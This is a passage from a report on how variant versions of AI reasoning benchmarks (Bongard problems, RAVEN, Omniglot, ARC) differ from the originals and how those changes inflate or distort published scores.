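Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) wanted a wider range of concepts for *Bongard-OpenWorld*. They extracted phrases from a large collection of web picture captions and asked people to write harder ones that need general knowledge, such as "a building in US capital". For each concept, ChatGPT then wrote one set of sentences that added distracting details and another that changed part of the concept so that it no longer applied. People searched the web for matching pictures and checked the finished problems. This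 produced 1,010 problems, each with its own concept. The best learning method scored 64% and people scored 91%, or 0.28 and 0.82 after correction for guessing.

These researchers also reported that machines did badly, but their collections differ more from Bongard's problems than Bongard-LOGO does, because both the pictures and the concepts are different. Riding a bicycle is an everyday category, and a vision model has been trained on many examples of it, whereas Bongard wanted the solver to construct a description that might be entirely new. A model trained on captioned photographs is in much the same position with these problems as Linhares's sonar operator is with no. 64.

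Vision-language models soon did far better on the Bongard-OpenWorld problems. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested several models on a hundred of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the test pictures with 96% accuracy, higher than the 91% that Wu and colleagues report for people, though on a different selection of problems. Both models were much worse at stating what the pictures had in common, even though the pictures were ordinary photographs. They got 13 and 10 concepts right out of a hundred when they saw each problem whole, and 32 and 53 when they described each picture separately and then worked from the descriptions.

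### Keeping the concepts and changing the pictures

A variant builder can also keep Bongard's concepts and make new pictures for them. In *Using Program Synthesis and Inductive Logic Programming to solve Bongard Problems*, Sonwane, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) created 14 problems whose concepts match 14 of Bongard's, and their system solved 8.

First, a program called DreamCoder looks for a short drawing program that reproduces each picture, inventing reusable commands such as "draw a circle of this radius" as it does so. The system then turns each drawing program into a list of logical facts about what the pen did and where it was. Finally, it searches for a logical rule that is true of the drawings on one side and false of those on the other. The answer is therefore a rule, which is much closer to what Bongard asked for than a sorted picture. For the version of no. 75, the rule compares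 the position of the triangle with the direction in which the arc opens. The system of Langenfeld and colleagues failed to solve the original of that problem.

Some of the other rules depend on the new pictures. In the version of no. 21, the system had to learn that one side of the problem contains a small shape. Its rule treats a polygon as small if the length of its sides is less than the number of its sides. This makes no sense as a definition of smallness, because comparing a length with a count gives a result that depends on the unit of length. The rule worked on drawings where the numbers happened to give the right answer. The system used the same comparison for no. 53.

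Sonwane and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot work directly on hand-drawn images, because some need curves or solid areas that its commands cannot produce. They also state in their summary that the test problems were synthetic. In the conclusion, however, they write more loosely that the approach can solve "certain Bongard problems", and their tables label the solved items with Bongard's own numbers. Someone who read only the conclusion and tables could easily believe that the system had solved eight problems from the book.

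The larger effort is Bongard-RWR ("Real-World Representations"). Małkiński and colleagues built it to find out why models did better on photographs than on Bongard's drawings. Models might find photographs easier because they had trained on so many, or the photographic collections might use easier concepts. To separate the two explanations, the researchers showed Bongard's concepts in photographs. In their version of problem no. 31, for example, real objects form one line on one side and two lines on the other.

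A language model proposed real-world scenes for each concept, and an image search found candidate pictures. This automatic process worked poorly, producing only 12 of the final 60 problems without manual changes. Another 24 needed manual changes to the pictures, and the researchers put together the remaining 24 by hand. For seven of those, they built scenes and photographed them.

The next table gives the percentage of problems for which each model stated the correct concept after describing every picture separately.

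| Model | Bongard's originals | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld | Bongard-RWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 | 42 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15 | 45 | 57 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 40 | 32 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 44 | 53 | 22 |

All four models did much better on the two photographic collections, which use everyday concepts, than on Bongard's drawings. When the photographs showed Bongard's concepts instead, that advantage disappeared, and three of the four models did worse than on the drawings. This is good evidence that the photographic collections were easier because of their concepts more than the style of their pictures. A high score on Bongard-HOI or Bongard-OpenWorld is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve Bongard's hundred problems.

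These models are from 2024, and the absolute numbers are out of date. The numbers also depend on the set-up. Wüst and colleagues used different instructions and marking, and got higher scores from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Bongard's originals. Comparisons across a row are safer because one team ran all the tests in the same way.

Thirty people who took the Bongard-RWR test solved 65% of the problems on average, and the weakest solved 23 out of 60. That average is higher than in the online study by Wüst and colleagues. The photographs may have helped, or the concepts that could be carried over to photographs may be the easier ones for people.

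Sixty problems are too few for fine comparisons, so members of the same team returned to generating them. *Bongard-RWR+* has 5,400 problems based on 54 of the 60. A model described each photograph and wrote fifteen new descriptions that kept the concept, and an image generator turned these into pictures. Two people checked every picture and discarded 30% of them. The checking mattered, because the accuracy of four models fell by about 4 to 9 points when the researchers deliberately put one rejected picture on each side of some small problems.

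The 5,400 problems are a little less varied than 5,400 independently made problems would be, because the researchers made ten versions of the left side and ten of the right for each source problem, then combined them in all hundred ways. A model that misses the concept in one of these problems will probably miss it in many of the other ninety-nine.

The results show the same mismatch between tasks that Wüst and colleagues found on the original drawings. InternVL2.5, the strongest of the four openly available models in the main tests, picked the correct concept from two options 91% of the time and from sixteen options 57% of the time. Corrected for chance, those scores are 0.82 and 0.54. When it had to assign a single new picture to a side, it was right 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A simple program that compared pictures by overall similarity did slightly better, at 52%.

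Performance also varied by concept. With sixteen options, InternVL2.5 solved about three quarters of the problems about size, shape and branching, but fewer than half of those about contour, rotation and angle. Bongard-LOGO leaves out both size and rotation, so the concepts it omits are not equally difficult for this model.

The researchers also checked whether generated pictures could stand in for photographs. They report correlations above 0.99 between scores on the two, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each correlation rests on only four points, for tests with two, four, eight and sixteen options. Accuracy falls as the number of options rises in almost any multiple-choice test, so scores on two quite different tests would also correlate strongly. Comparing the scores by concept is more informative. For 40 of 54 concepts, the scores on real and generated pictures differed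 by no more than 10 points. For seven they differed by more than 20, and the generated pictures were easier in all seven. Overall, the generated pictures are a reasonably good substitute, though a little easier than photographs.

They also found that models did better when the pictures on a side were more varied. InternVL2.5 scored 50% on the least varied problems and 62% on the most varied. If the concept is "vertical" and every example is a tree, a solver may reasonably think of nature or the colour green. Bongard chose his examples by hand to exclude such rival ideas, but a generator needs explicit instructions to do so.

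### A clue in the wrong answers

A generator can also add unintended features to a test. The best-known case comes from another kind of visual puzzle, Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists have used as an intelligence test since the 1930s. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The pictures change along each row according to some rule, and the solver chooses the picture that completes the pattern.

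RAVEN (2019) is a large machine-generated collection of such puzzles with eight options each, so guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. To make the wrong options plausible, the program created each one by changing a single attribute of the right answer. As a result, the right answer can be identified from the options alone.

Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. Three wrong options change only the shape (to a square, circle or pentagon), two change only the size (to small or medium), and two change only the colour (to white or grey). Of the eight options, five are triangles, six are large and six are black, so someone who hasn't seen the puzzle can find the right answer by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

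The vote can fail only when all seven wrong options change the same attribute. Wrong options that change the same attribute are otherwise identical, so each must have a different value of that attribute. Every wrong value therefore appears only once. If *n* of the wrong options change the shape, the right shape appears 8 − *n* times, which is at least twice unless *n* is 7.

Bongard-LOGO makes many of its free-form negatives in a similar way, by altering a command in the correct drawing. This reveals little in Bongard-LOGO because the solver is already shown six correct drawings, whereas in RAVEN the solver has to find the correct picture.

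Hu and colleagues exposed the flaw in 2021 by training networks on the eight answer options without the puzzle. On RAVEN, these networks did far better than guessing. This answer-only test takes little effort and works for any multiple-choice collection, because a system that isn't given the question should do no better than chance.

Designing the wrong options more carefully removes the clue. Suppose the options vary in three attributes with two values each, such as triangle or square, large or small, and black or white. If all eight combinations appear as options, every value appears four times and a vote ends in a tie. A solver who has not seen the puzzle then has one chance in eight of choosing correctly. Hu and colleagues released a repaired collection, I-RAVEN, with options balanced in this way.

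Later networks also do well on I-RAVEN, the repaired test. Song and Yuan report that the best version of Triple-CFN scored 99.4% on RAVEN and 99.6% on I-RAVEN. Two earlier networks in their comparison, SAVIR-T and SCL, also scored a few points higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. Since voting no longer works on I-RAVEN, these networks must be using the puzzle.

They may still be using regularities that hold only in puzzles from the same program. Song and Yuan also tested Triple-CFN on PGM, another generated collection of matrix puzzles with eight options. An enhanced version scored 99.3% when the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles, and 98.0% when they paired familiar attributes in new ways. It scored only 18.5% when the attributes took values outside the range it had trained on. It scored 13.2%, less than a percentage point above guessing, when the test puzzles applied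 rules to the colour of shapes and the training puzzles had not.

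## Easier comparisons and more practice: the Omniglot record

Triple-CFN's scores on PGM depended heavily on which puzzles it was trained on. Training matters just as much in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters for testing whether machines can learn from one example. Most researchers who used Omniglot kept its drawings but gave their systems more training and had them choose between characters that are easier to tell apart. Omniglot's creators later retrained one popular network under several sets of rules, which makes it possible to estimate how much each change affected its scores.

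### Five tasks from a single drawing

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, took 50 alphabets from omniglot.com, a website about writing systems. Some are in everyday use, such as Hebrew and Korean, and others come from television shows and video games. People recruited online copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad. The collection has 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. It includes the finished images and a record of the movements used to draw them.

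The challenge is to build one model that can do five things with these characters. In one-shot classification, the model is given one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. It also has to split a character into pen strokes in the right order, and draw new examples of a character from a single drawing. Finally, it has to invent characters that would fit an alphabet, given a few of its characters, and invent characters with no alphabet to follow.

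All 20 options in the classification task come from the same alphabet, so they often look alike. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) describes 20 runs of 20 test drawings, or 400 classifications, so each mistake changes the score by a quarter of a percentage point. For the other four tasks, judges saw human and machine work side by side and tried to pick out the machine's. An accuracy of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

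Before the test, a system may practise on a "background set" of 964 characters from 30 alphabets, along with the pen movements used to draw them. None of those alphabets appears in the test.

Lake and colleagues also built a model for the challenge, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the small pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins. BPL learned a library of 1,250 movements from the background set. It also learned how strokes usually connect, for example that about half of them start along an earlier stroke. To compare two drawings, BPL finds the programs most likely to have produced one drawing, adjusts those programs slightly, and checks how well they redraw the other.

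Lake and colleagues report that BPL had a classification error rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.5% for an ordinary image network. Forty people averaged 4.5%, but they could probably do better, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. Judges correctly identified BPL's new examples of a character 52% of the time, its new characters for a given alphabet 49% of the time, and the characters it invented without a given alphabet 51% of the time. BPL did worst at reproducing the order and direction of strokes, where judges who watched films of the drawing were right 59% of the time.

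### A variant built for meta-learning

In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested a new kind of network, the matching network, on Omniglot. It favours the label of the example most similar to the test drawing, much like the nearest-neighbour methods tried on Bongard-LOGO. It learns what counts as similar through meta-learning, on practice problems like those in the test.

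Their version of the task differed from the original in three main ways. They picked the options "independent of alphabet", so a solver might have to find a Korean character among Greek, Hebrew and Braille ones, and could reject many of them by their general style. They used 1,200 characters for practice instead of 964. They also rotated the drawings in quarter turns, and later papers count each rotated version as a separate character, which turns 1,200 characters into 4,800.

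*Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot* (2017) points out that a symmetric character looks the same after some rotations, even though each rotation counts as a separate class. If two classes that look the same appear as options in one problem, nobody can tell which is right. This hardly affects the scores. Rotating the 423 remaining characters gives 1,692 test classes, so 19 randomly chosen wrong options have only about a 3% chance of including another rotation of the right character, whether or not the character is symmetric.

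Vinyals and colleagues credit the rotations and the set of 1,200 characters to an earlier 2016 paper by Santoro and colleagues, which also mixed alphabets. But other researchers mostly copied the Vinyals version. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) describes its set-up as identical to that version, and *Learning to Compare* (2017) follows the same rules. By 2021, most published research on classifying Omniglot characters used mixed alphabets, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021).

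Researchers knew that the two tests differed. In *Attentive Recurrent Comparators*, Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati (2017) reported results on both in separate tables and called the mixed-alphabet task "much simpler".

Even so, scores from different papers are a poor guide to how much easier the modified task is. A Siamese network, which judges whether two drawings show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0% on the original task. Vinyals and colleagues' own version of the network had an error rate of 12.0% on the supposedly easier task. They had shrunk the images from 105 pixels across to 28, which may explain some of the difference.

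### One network under four sets of rules

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who created Omniglot, made a better comparison in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). They reviewed three years of results and retrained a prototypical network, a type introduced in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017). This network picks the class whose examples have the nearest average. With one example per class there is nothing to average, so it works like a matching network with a different measure of distance.

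The table gives error rates in percent. Lake and colleagues produced the lower three network results by retraining. Snell and colleagues published the 4.0% figure for the popular variant.

| Rules | Wrong options | Background alphabets | Background classes | Prototypical network | BPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular variant | Any alphabet | 40 | 4,800 | 4.0 | – |
| One alphabet, with rotated classes | Same alphabet | 30 | 3,856 | 6.0 | – |
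| Original | Same alphabet | 30 | 964 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| Five alphabets | Same alphabet | 5 | 146 | 30.1 | 4.2 |

(The closing discussion of the 2019 review gives BPL's error on the original task as 4.5%, but its table and the 2015 article both have 3.3%.)

The network's error rises by 9.7 points from the popular variant to the original. Only 2.0 points come from the first step, which adds similar-looking options and removes ten background alphabets. The other 7.7 come from removing the rotated characters. Cutting the background set from thirty alphabets to five adds another 16.4 points to the network's error, but less than one point to BPL's. Extra practice apparently helped this network much more than easier options did.

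These shares are rough because other things changed at each step. The first step compares results from two research teams, and Snell and colleagues tested on 1,000 random problems that included rotated characters. That step also changes both the options and the number of background alphabets, so the 2.0 points cannot be divided between the two changes.

At the second step, the network's practice problems went from 60 options to 20, because most alphabets do not have 60 characters unless rotated ones count. Snell and colleagues found that practising with more options gives better results, so this change probably accounts for some of the 7.7 points. At the last step, Lake and colleagues trained for a fixed length of time instead of stopping when results on a separate set of problems no longer improved. That might account for a little of the 16.4 points, but is unlikely to account for most of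 them.

With 20 options, guessing has little effect on the scores. Corrected for chance, they are 0.96 on the popular variant, 0.86 on the original and 0.68 on the version with five alphabets. The transfer gap between the variant and the original is 0.10, or 0.27 if the five-alphabet version is taken as the original.

The gap of 0.10 determines whether the network looks as good as a person. Its error rate of 4.0% appears slightly better than the human 4.5%, but comparing the two would be the mistake this report is about, because the people had to choose between characters from one alphabet and would presumably make fewer mistakes with mixed ones. On the task the people did, the network made three times as many errors. Snell and colleagues did not claim to match people, but they called their results the state of the art "on this dataset", a phrase from which a reader can't tell that the dataset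 has more than one test.

### What similar options do on their own

Another system gives a cleaner estimate of how much the wrong options affect the error rate. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) describes a program that does not train on any background characters. It treats the ink in a drawing as a cloud of points, covers the cloud with ten overlapping blobs, and scatters new points from those blobs to get a fuller version of the character. It then measures how well two such versions overlap. The program was wrong 15.8% of the time with 20 options from mixed alphabets and 29.0% of the time with 20 options from one alphabet.

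Practice cannot explain this difference of 13.2 points, since there was none. The difference in the table is only 2.0 points, probably because a network that has practised on thousands of characters has already learned to notice small differences. How much each change contributes to the rise therefore depends on the system, and probably on the order in which the changes are removed.

Vinyals and colleagues had seen the effect of similar options in their own experiments with photographs. When the five options were random kinds of object, their matching network was right 93.2% of the time and an ordinary image classifier 87.6%. When all five were breeds of dog, and neither network had trained on dogs, the scores fell to 58.8% and 59.8%, so the matching network no longer had an advantage. They suspected that it did badly because it had practised on random mixtures of classes, and thought that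 practice on similar classes might fix this.

The results of Shyam and colleagues fit that explanation. Their network compares two drawings by alternating between small glimpses of each. For the within-alphabet test, they trained it on characters from the same alphabet, and its error rate was 1.5%, compared with 2.5% on the mixed-alphabet test. Two simpler versions of the network also did better on the within-alphabet test, which Shyam and colleagues consider harder. The background sets and test characters also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but a test with similar options is evidently not harder for every system.

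They described the 1.5% as the first "super-human" result by a general-purpose model that uses only pixels. This claim is about the original classification problems, so it is much better founded than one based on mixed alphabets would be. But according to the 2019 review, the network needed both rotated classes and randomly distorted images in addition to the original training data. It also did only one of the five tasks.

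### The other four tasks

A matching network can identify which of 20 characters is closest to a new one, but it cannot draw another example or show where the pen started. Researchers who adopted the popular variant mostly left those tasks out, which made this limitation easier to overlook than if they had reported low scores.

Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, list which tasks BPL and nine later systems attempted. Five of the nine attempted only classification, and none attempted more than three tasks. The 2019 review also found that no new system had attempted all five tasks.

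Some networks could generate characters. Lake and colleagues, who had built a rival model, thought that the networks' new examples often varied too much or too little and had poorly formed strokes. They doubted that these examples would fool judges, but nobody had run that test on the networks.

The tasks belong together because results on each one narrow the possible explanations for a good score on the others. A system might match two drawings by comparing their overall shape, as the decision tree on Bongard's no. 71 used perimeter. The same trick seems much less likely to let it draw convincing new examples, break the character into strokes and extend an alphabet. Classification is only a small part of how people recognise letters, and the 2019 review recalls Hofstadter's 1985 argument that recognising letters in all the ways people do contains most of the fundamental problems of AI.

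### Was the variant a reasonable choice?

Mixing alphabets helps research on meta-learning because it provides the huge supply of practice problems the method needs. Most alphabets have too few characters to make a problem with 60 options on their own, and Lake and colleagues had to leave out alphabets with fewer than 20 characters when they retrained the network on the original task.

To compare methods, people also need common rules more than the original ones. Vinyals and colleagues claimed an improvement from 88.0% to 93.8% over competing methods, and measured both figures on their own variant. That claim does not depend on human performance or on the other four tasks.

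It is less clear whether the variant ranks methods correctly. The 2019 review reports results on both the popular variant and the original task for the prototypical network and the variational homoencoder, a network that can also generate characters. The prototypical network did better on both, by 0.8 points on the variant and 5.0 on the original. The variant preserved their order but made two quite different systems look almost equal.

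High scores can also make a test seem too easy to be useful. *Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot*, which quadrupled the number of characters by rotation, concludes that the dataset is "too simple" to make full use of its method. Yet with five alphabets and no rotation, an ordinary prototypical network got three characters in ten wrong.

Lake and colleagues had reason to favor BPL. They had built it, and their review argues that machines need the kind of knowledge it has built in, such as that characters consist of strokes and that strokes connect in a few standard ways. They retrained the network mostly with its default settings, so someone who tuned it more carefully might have beaten 13.7%. In 2015, they treated the test with five alphabets as an additional experiment, but by 2019 they were describing learning from about five alphabets as the challenge itself,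 and BPL's lead is largest in that condition.

Their reason was that most people know only one or a few alphabets. They object to rotated characters for the same reason. They accept that random distortions might stand in for what the human visual system already does, but see no human counterpart to thousands of extra letters. An advocate of rotation could answer that it needs no new drawings, so a network trained on rotated copies of five alphabets is still trained on only five. That seems fair if the claim is about accuracy, but if the claim is that a machine learns from as little experience as a person, the extra classes have to count as experience.

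BPL's preparation was also unusual, because it learned from pen movements while most of the networks learned from images alone. The original rules let everyone use those recordings, but they don't guarantee success. When Polis and Ilin gave their network pen paths instead of images, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 85.5%. The comparison is imperfect because BPL gets only images in the test, but it suggests that BPL's built-in structure matters more than the recordings do.

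None of this undermines the main complaint about the variant. Shyam and colleagues, who were trying to beat BPL, had already said in 2017 that mixing alphabets made the task simpler.

### Results since the review

The 2021 network of Polis and Ilin outperformed BPL on the original classification task. It divides each drawing into a grid of small regions, relates the regions within each drawing, and then looks for matching regions between the two drawings. After training on the thirty background alphabets without rotated characters, it had an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.3% for BPL and 4.5% for people. Its lead over BPL is only about three characters out of 400, but it followed the task's original rules. Its result therefore shows that the 13.7% error rate of one network in the 2019 review was not a limit on networks in general.

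Polis and Ilin go further and say that they solve the classification challenge perfectly, but their 100% score depends on a change in the conditions. The people in the 2015 study saw one test drawing at a time. The program receives all 20 together, is told that each shows a different character, and finds the best overall pairing. If it can identify 19 of them, it can match the last one by elimination.

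With five background alphabets and no rotated characters, their network also struggled. Its error rate was 21%, about five times BPL's. Adding rotated characters reduced it to 4.9%. With thirty alphabets, rotation had reduced the error rate only from 2.5% to 1.75%, so it helps most when a system has little other data to learn from.

Two later systems again used one model for several tasks. Feinman and Lake kept BPL's representation of a character as a sequence of strokes, but used neural networks to learn what strokes look like and how they fit together. Their model attempts four of the five tasks, omitting the generation of new characters for a given alphabet. Its classification error rate was 5.7%. The other three tasks it attempts have no scores to compare with BPL's, because Feinman and Lake judged the drawings by eye and left tests with human judges for later.

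Zou and Kurtz's program also attempts four tasks, leaving out the division into strokes, which they consider less central. They see it as a challenge to the view that a machine needs built-in structure or earlier practice to succeed at Omniglot. The evidence from classification is weak, since the program's 29.0% error rate is nearly nine times BPL's. Still, with no background training, it did about as well as the prototypical network trained on five alphabets.

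Zou and Kurtz's results on drawing are stronger. Twenty judges picked out the machine's work 52% of the time when it invented characters for an alphabet and 47.5% of the time when it invented them freely. Neither rate differs reliably from chance. For new examples of a given character, the judges were right 57.5% of the time, which is reliably above chance, so Zou and Kurtz overstate their results when they call the drawings indistinguishable from human ones. Their judges also compared sets of four drawings, while the judges of BPL's new examples had more evidence because they compared sets of nine.

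The original rules are hard to apply to today's large models that take both images and text. Omniglot limits practice to thirty alphabets, or five in the stricter version, but developers train these models on huge amounts of web material that may well include the alphabets on omniglot.com. A high score could show that such a model recognises characters well, but we could infer little from it about how much experience the model needed to learn a new one.

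## Training on altered copies of the test: the ARC record

Omniglot's rules limit how much a system may practise before the test. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has no such limit, because its designer, François Chollet, meant practice to be useless. He published this collection of grid puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns to do things it was neither designed nor trained for. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), ARC's defining feature is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its puzzles.

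Developers still found ways to prepare, by training their systems on altered copies of the puzzles and on large numbers of machine-made ones. By the end of 2026 the best contest entry solved nine in ten of the hidden original puzzles, though this training may not be the reason.

### How the puzzles work

An ARC puzzle starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and that rule might be to fill each closed outline with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has at most two attempts to produce the second, with every cell correct. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, so blind guessing almost never works and scores need no correction for chance.

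An ARC solver never has to state the rule, unlike someone solving a Bongard problem. A correct grid is only indirect evidence that the solver found the right rule, though it is better evidence than a correctly sorted drawing because there are far more ways to get a grid wrong.

People made all the puzzles and gave each one a different rule. Solving them requires no language or schooling, only ideas that children normally have by about age four, such as what counts as an object.

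The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public puzzles for training, another 400 for evaluation, and two hidden sets. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test and a yearly contest, checks commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which could leak because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers. It scores contest entries on a fully private set. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, 120 in each hidden set.

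Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. So every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle can be solved without special training, but a typical person might still miss many of them.

### Practising for puzzles nobody has seen

The easiest way to produce practice puzzles is augmentation, in which a developer turns one puzzle into hundreds by rotating or reflecting the grids or swapping their colours. This works for ARC because the developer changes the inputs and outputs together, though it would spoil some of Bongard's problems. If blocks fall to the bottom of the grid in the original, they slide to the left in a copy rotated a quarter turn clockwise, so the copy has a different rule but is still a valid puzzle.

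Developers can also use test-time training, in which the program adjusts its network to the examples in each new puzzle before answering. It usually trains on augmented copies because three example pairs are so few. Entries using this method reached 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024.

Other developers generate new puzzles from scratch. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, who won a paper award in the 2024 contest, had language models write short programs modelled on hand-written ones. Each program contains a rule and a method for producing grids that the rule applies to. One resulting collection, ARC-Heavy, has about 200,000 puzzles.

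NVARC, a team of two researchers at NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest by combining generated puzzles with test-time training. It solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for about 20 cents each, while the runner-up solved 16.53%. NVIDIA reports that the team's model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), outperformed far larger ones.

NVARC's generated puzzles are variants in much the same way as the problems in Bongard-LOGO. But the team used them only for training and reported its score on the hidden originals, so its result doesn't depend on any assumption about transfer. In its announcement, NVIDIA called the entry a breakthrough in "AGI-style reasoning" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). That is a strong claim to base on solving a quarter of a set of puzzles that untrained people can solve.

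### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Inspired by the brain, it joins a slow module for planning to a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, HRM scored 41% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. Posts about it on X drew more than four million views.

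ARC Prize examined the model that August. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, explains that HRM answers a puzzle without seeing the puzzle's examples. The developers split every puzzle into its separate pairs of grids and gave the puzzle a code, which the network represents as a list of numbers. The network trains by trying to produce the second grid of a pair from the first grid and the code, and its errors are used to adjust both the network and the code's numbers. In the test, it receives only the new grid and the same code.

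If a puzzle's rule is to fill closed outlines with yellow, training has to make the puzzle's code represent that rule. Each augmented copy has its own code, so a copy with yellow and blue swapped has a code for filling outlines with blue. After training, HRM answers many augmented copies of the test grid, reverses the alterations in its answers, and takes the most common result.

HRM can therefore answer only puzzles whose codes were part of its training. Answering a new puzzle requires retraining the model with that puzzle's examples included. This also explains the figure of 1,000 training puzzles. The actual total was 960: the 400 public training puzzles, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles on which Wang and colleagues then reported their score.

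ARC Prize ran the whole process on hidden puzzles and repeated parts of it with changes.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set, as claimed | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, hidden set | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, hidden set | 2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public set, trained only on the examples from those 400 puzzles | 31% |

The claimed accuracy held up fairly well. ARC Prize considers a nine-point drop on the high side of normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. The hidden set also had only 100 puzzles, which by itself makes the 32% score uncertain by about five points either way. ARC Prize would have expected a score of 10% or less from a model that had only overfitted to the public set.

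The explanation for that accuracy held up much less well. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard design behind language models, the score came within about five points of HRM's without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. Repeated refinement mattered far more. Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Augmentation was also essential, but 300 altered copies of each puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000.

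The fourth row of the table shows that leaving out 560 of the 960 puzzles lowered HRM's score by only ten points, so about three quarters of its score came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. The network could still learn something about one evaluation puzzle from the other 399. A stricter experiment would train a new network for each puzzle, as Isaac Liao and Albert Gu did with CompressARC, a tiny network that learns one puzzle in about 20 minutes and then answers it. CompressARC solved about 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize did not have time to try this with HRM but guessed that the score would be similar.

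### Is that still the same test?

ARC Prize says that HRM's training involved no leak, because it never included the answers to the test grids. That seems right, since every solver gets the examples and ARC's rules do not forbid training on them, even for the nine hours that the run on the hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 took.

Whether HRM changed the task depends on what counts as the solver. ARC is meant to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. The trained HRM network can't do this because it has no way to receive examples. The learning happens during training, with help from people who knew that rotated and recoloured copies would make valid puzzles. If the solver is the whole process, 32% is a fair score on the original test. But treating that score as evidence that the trained network can solve unfamiliar puzzles substitutes one task for another.

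HRM's developers had also tried the more usual method of showing the network the examples. They told ARC Prize that this worked well on larger ARC-like collections, but that codes worked much better on ARC itself, which has very little data. ARC Prize did not check this. If they are right, ARC's small size encouraged a method that works only on puzzles known in advance.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the idea in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won the top paper award in the 2025 contest. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a public copy of TRM depends on its puzzle codes. The model solved 40% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with the right codes, but none with the same blank code for every puzzle or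 a random wrong code for each.

That zero is weaker evidence against TRM than it looks, because the code takes the place of the examples, and a person given no examples, or those of another puzzle, would also solve almost nothing. But a person can look at the examples of a new puzzle, while TRM needs more training. Roye-Azar and colleagues likewise say that their result does not imply leakage in the usual sense, but that it raises questions about using the model on "genuinely new tasks".

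TRM scored 29.25% with a single unaltered copy of each test grid, and voting over 1,000 altered copies raised that to 40%. The score was already 38.25% after the first of the repeated reasoning steps that give the model its name, so the later steps added little at this stage.

An ordinary design again does about as well. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer with a learned code for each puzzle, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Like TRM, it did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 7% and CompressARC scored 4%. What these small networks learn from a puzzle's own examples is much less useful when the rules are more complex.

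### Hidden puzzles that resemble public ones

Large language models need no puzzle codes, because they take the examples directly as rows of digits. Their developers train them on vast amounts of public text, which may include the public ARC puzzles and many discussions of them. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, a model can do well on them because it was trained on puzzles of the same type, even though the hidden puzzles were never in its training data. Chollet and colleagues call this "knowledge overfitting." Hiding the test set cannot prevent it, and the same limit applies when researchers use hidden sets to test whether AI systems behave as intended.

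ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and referred to the digit 6 as magenta, matching the colours ARC uses to display those digits. The model could not have learned these colours from the input, and the report concludes that Google's training data contained plenty of ARC material.

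This is strong evidence of exposure, but it only weakly supports the claim that exposure raised the score, since a model could pick up the colour scheme from web pages about ARC without getting better at finding rules. ARC Prize (2025) was more confident that exposure helped when it announced that year's contest results. It believed that knowledge overfitting was helping models solve the puzzles, though it was unsure how much and could not tell whether developers had caused it deliberately. It also accepted that reasoning models had made real progress and could adapt to problems somewhat different from their training data.

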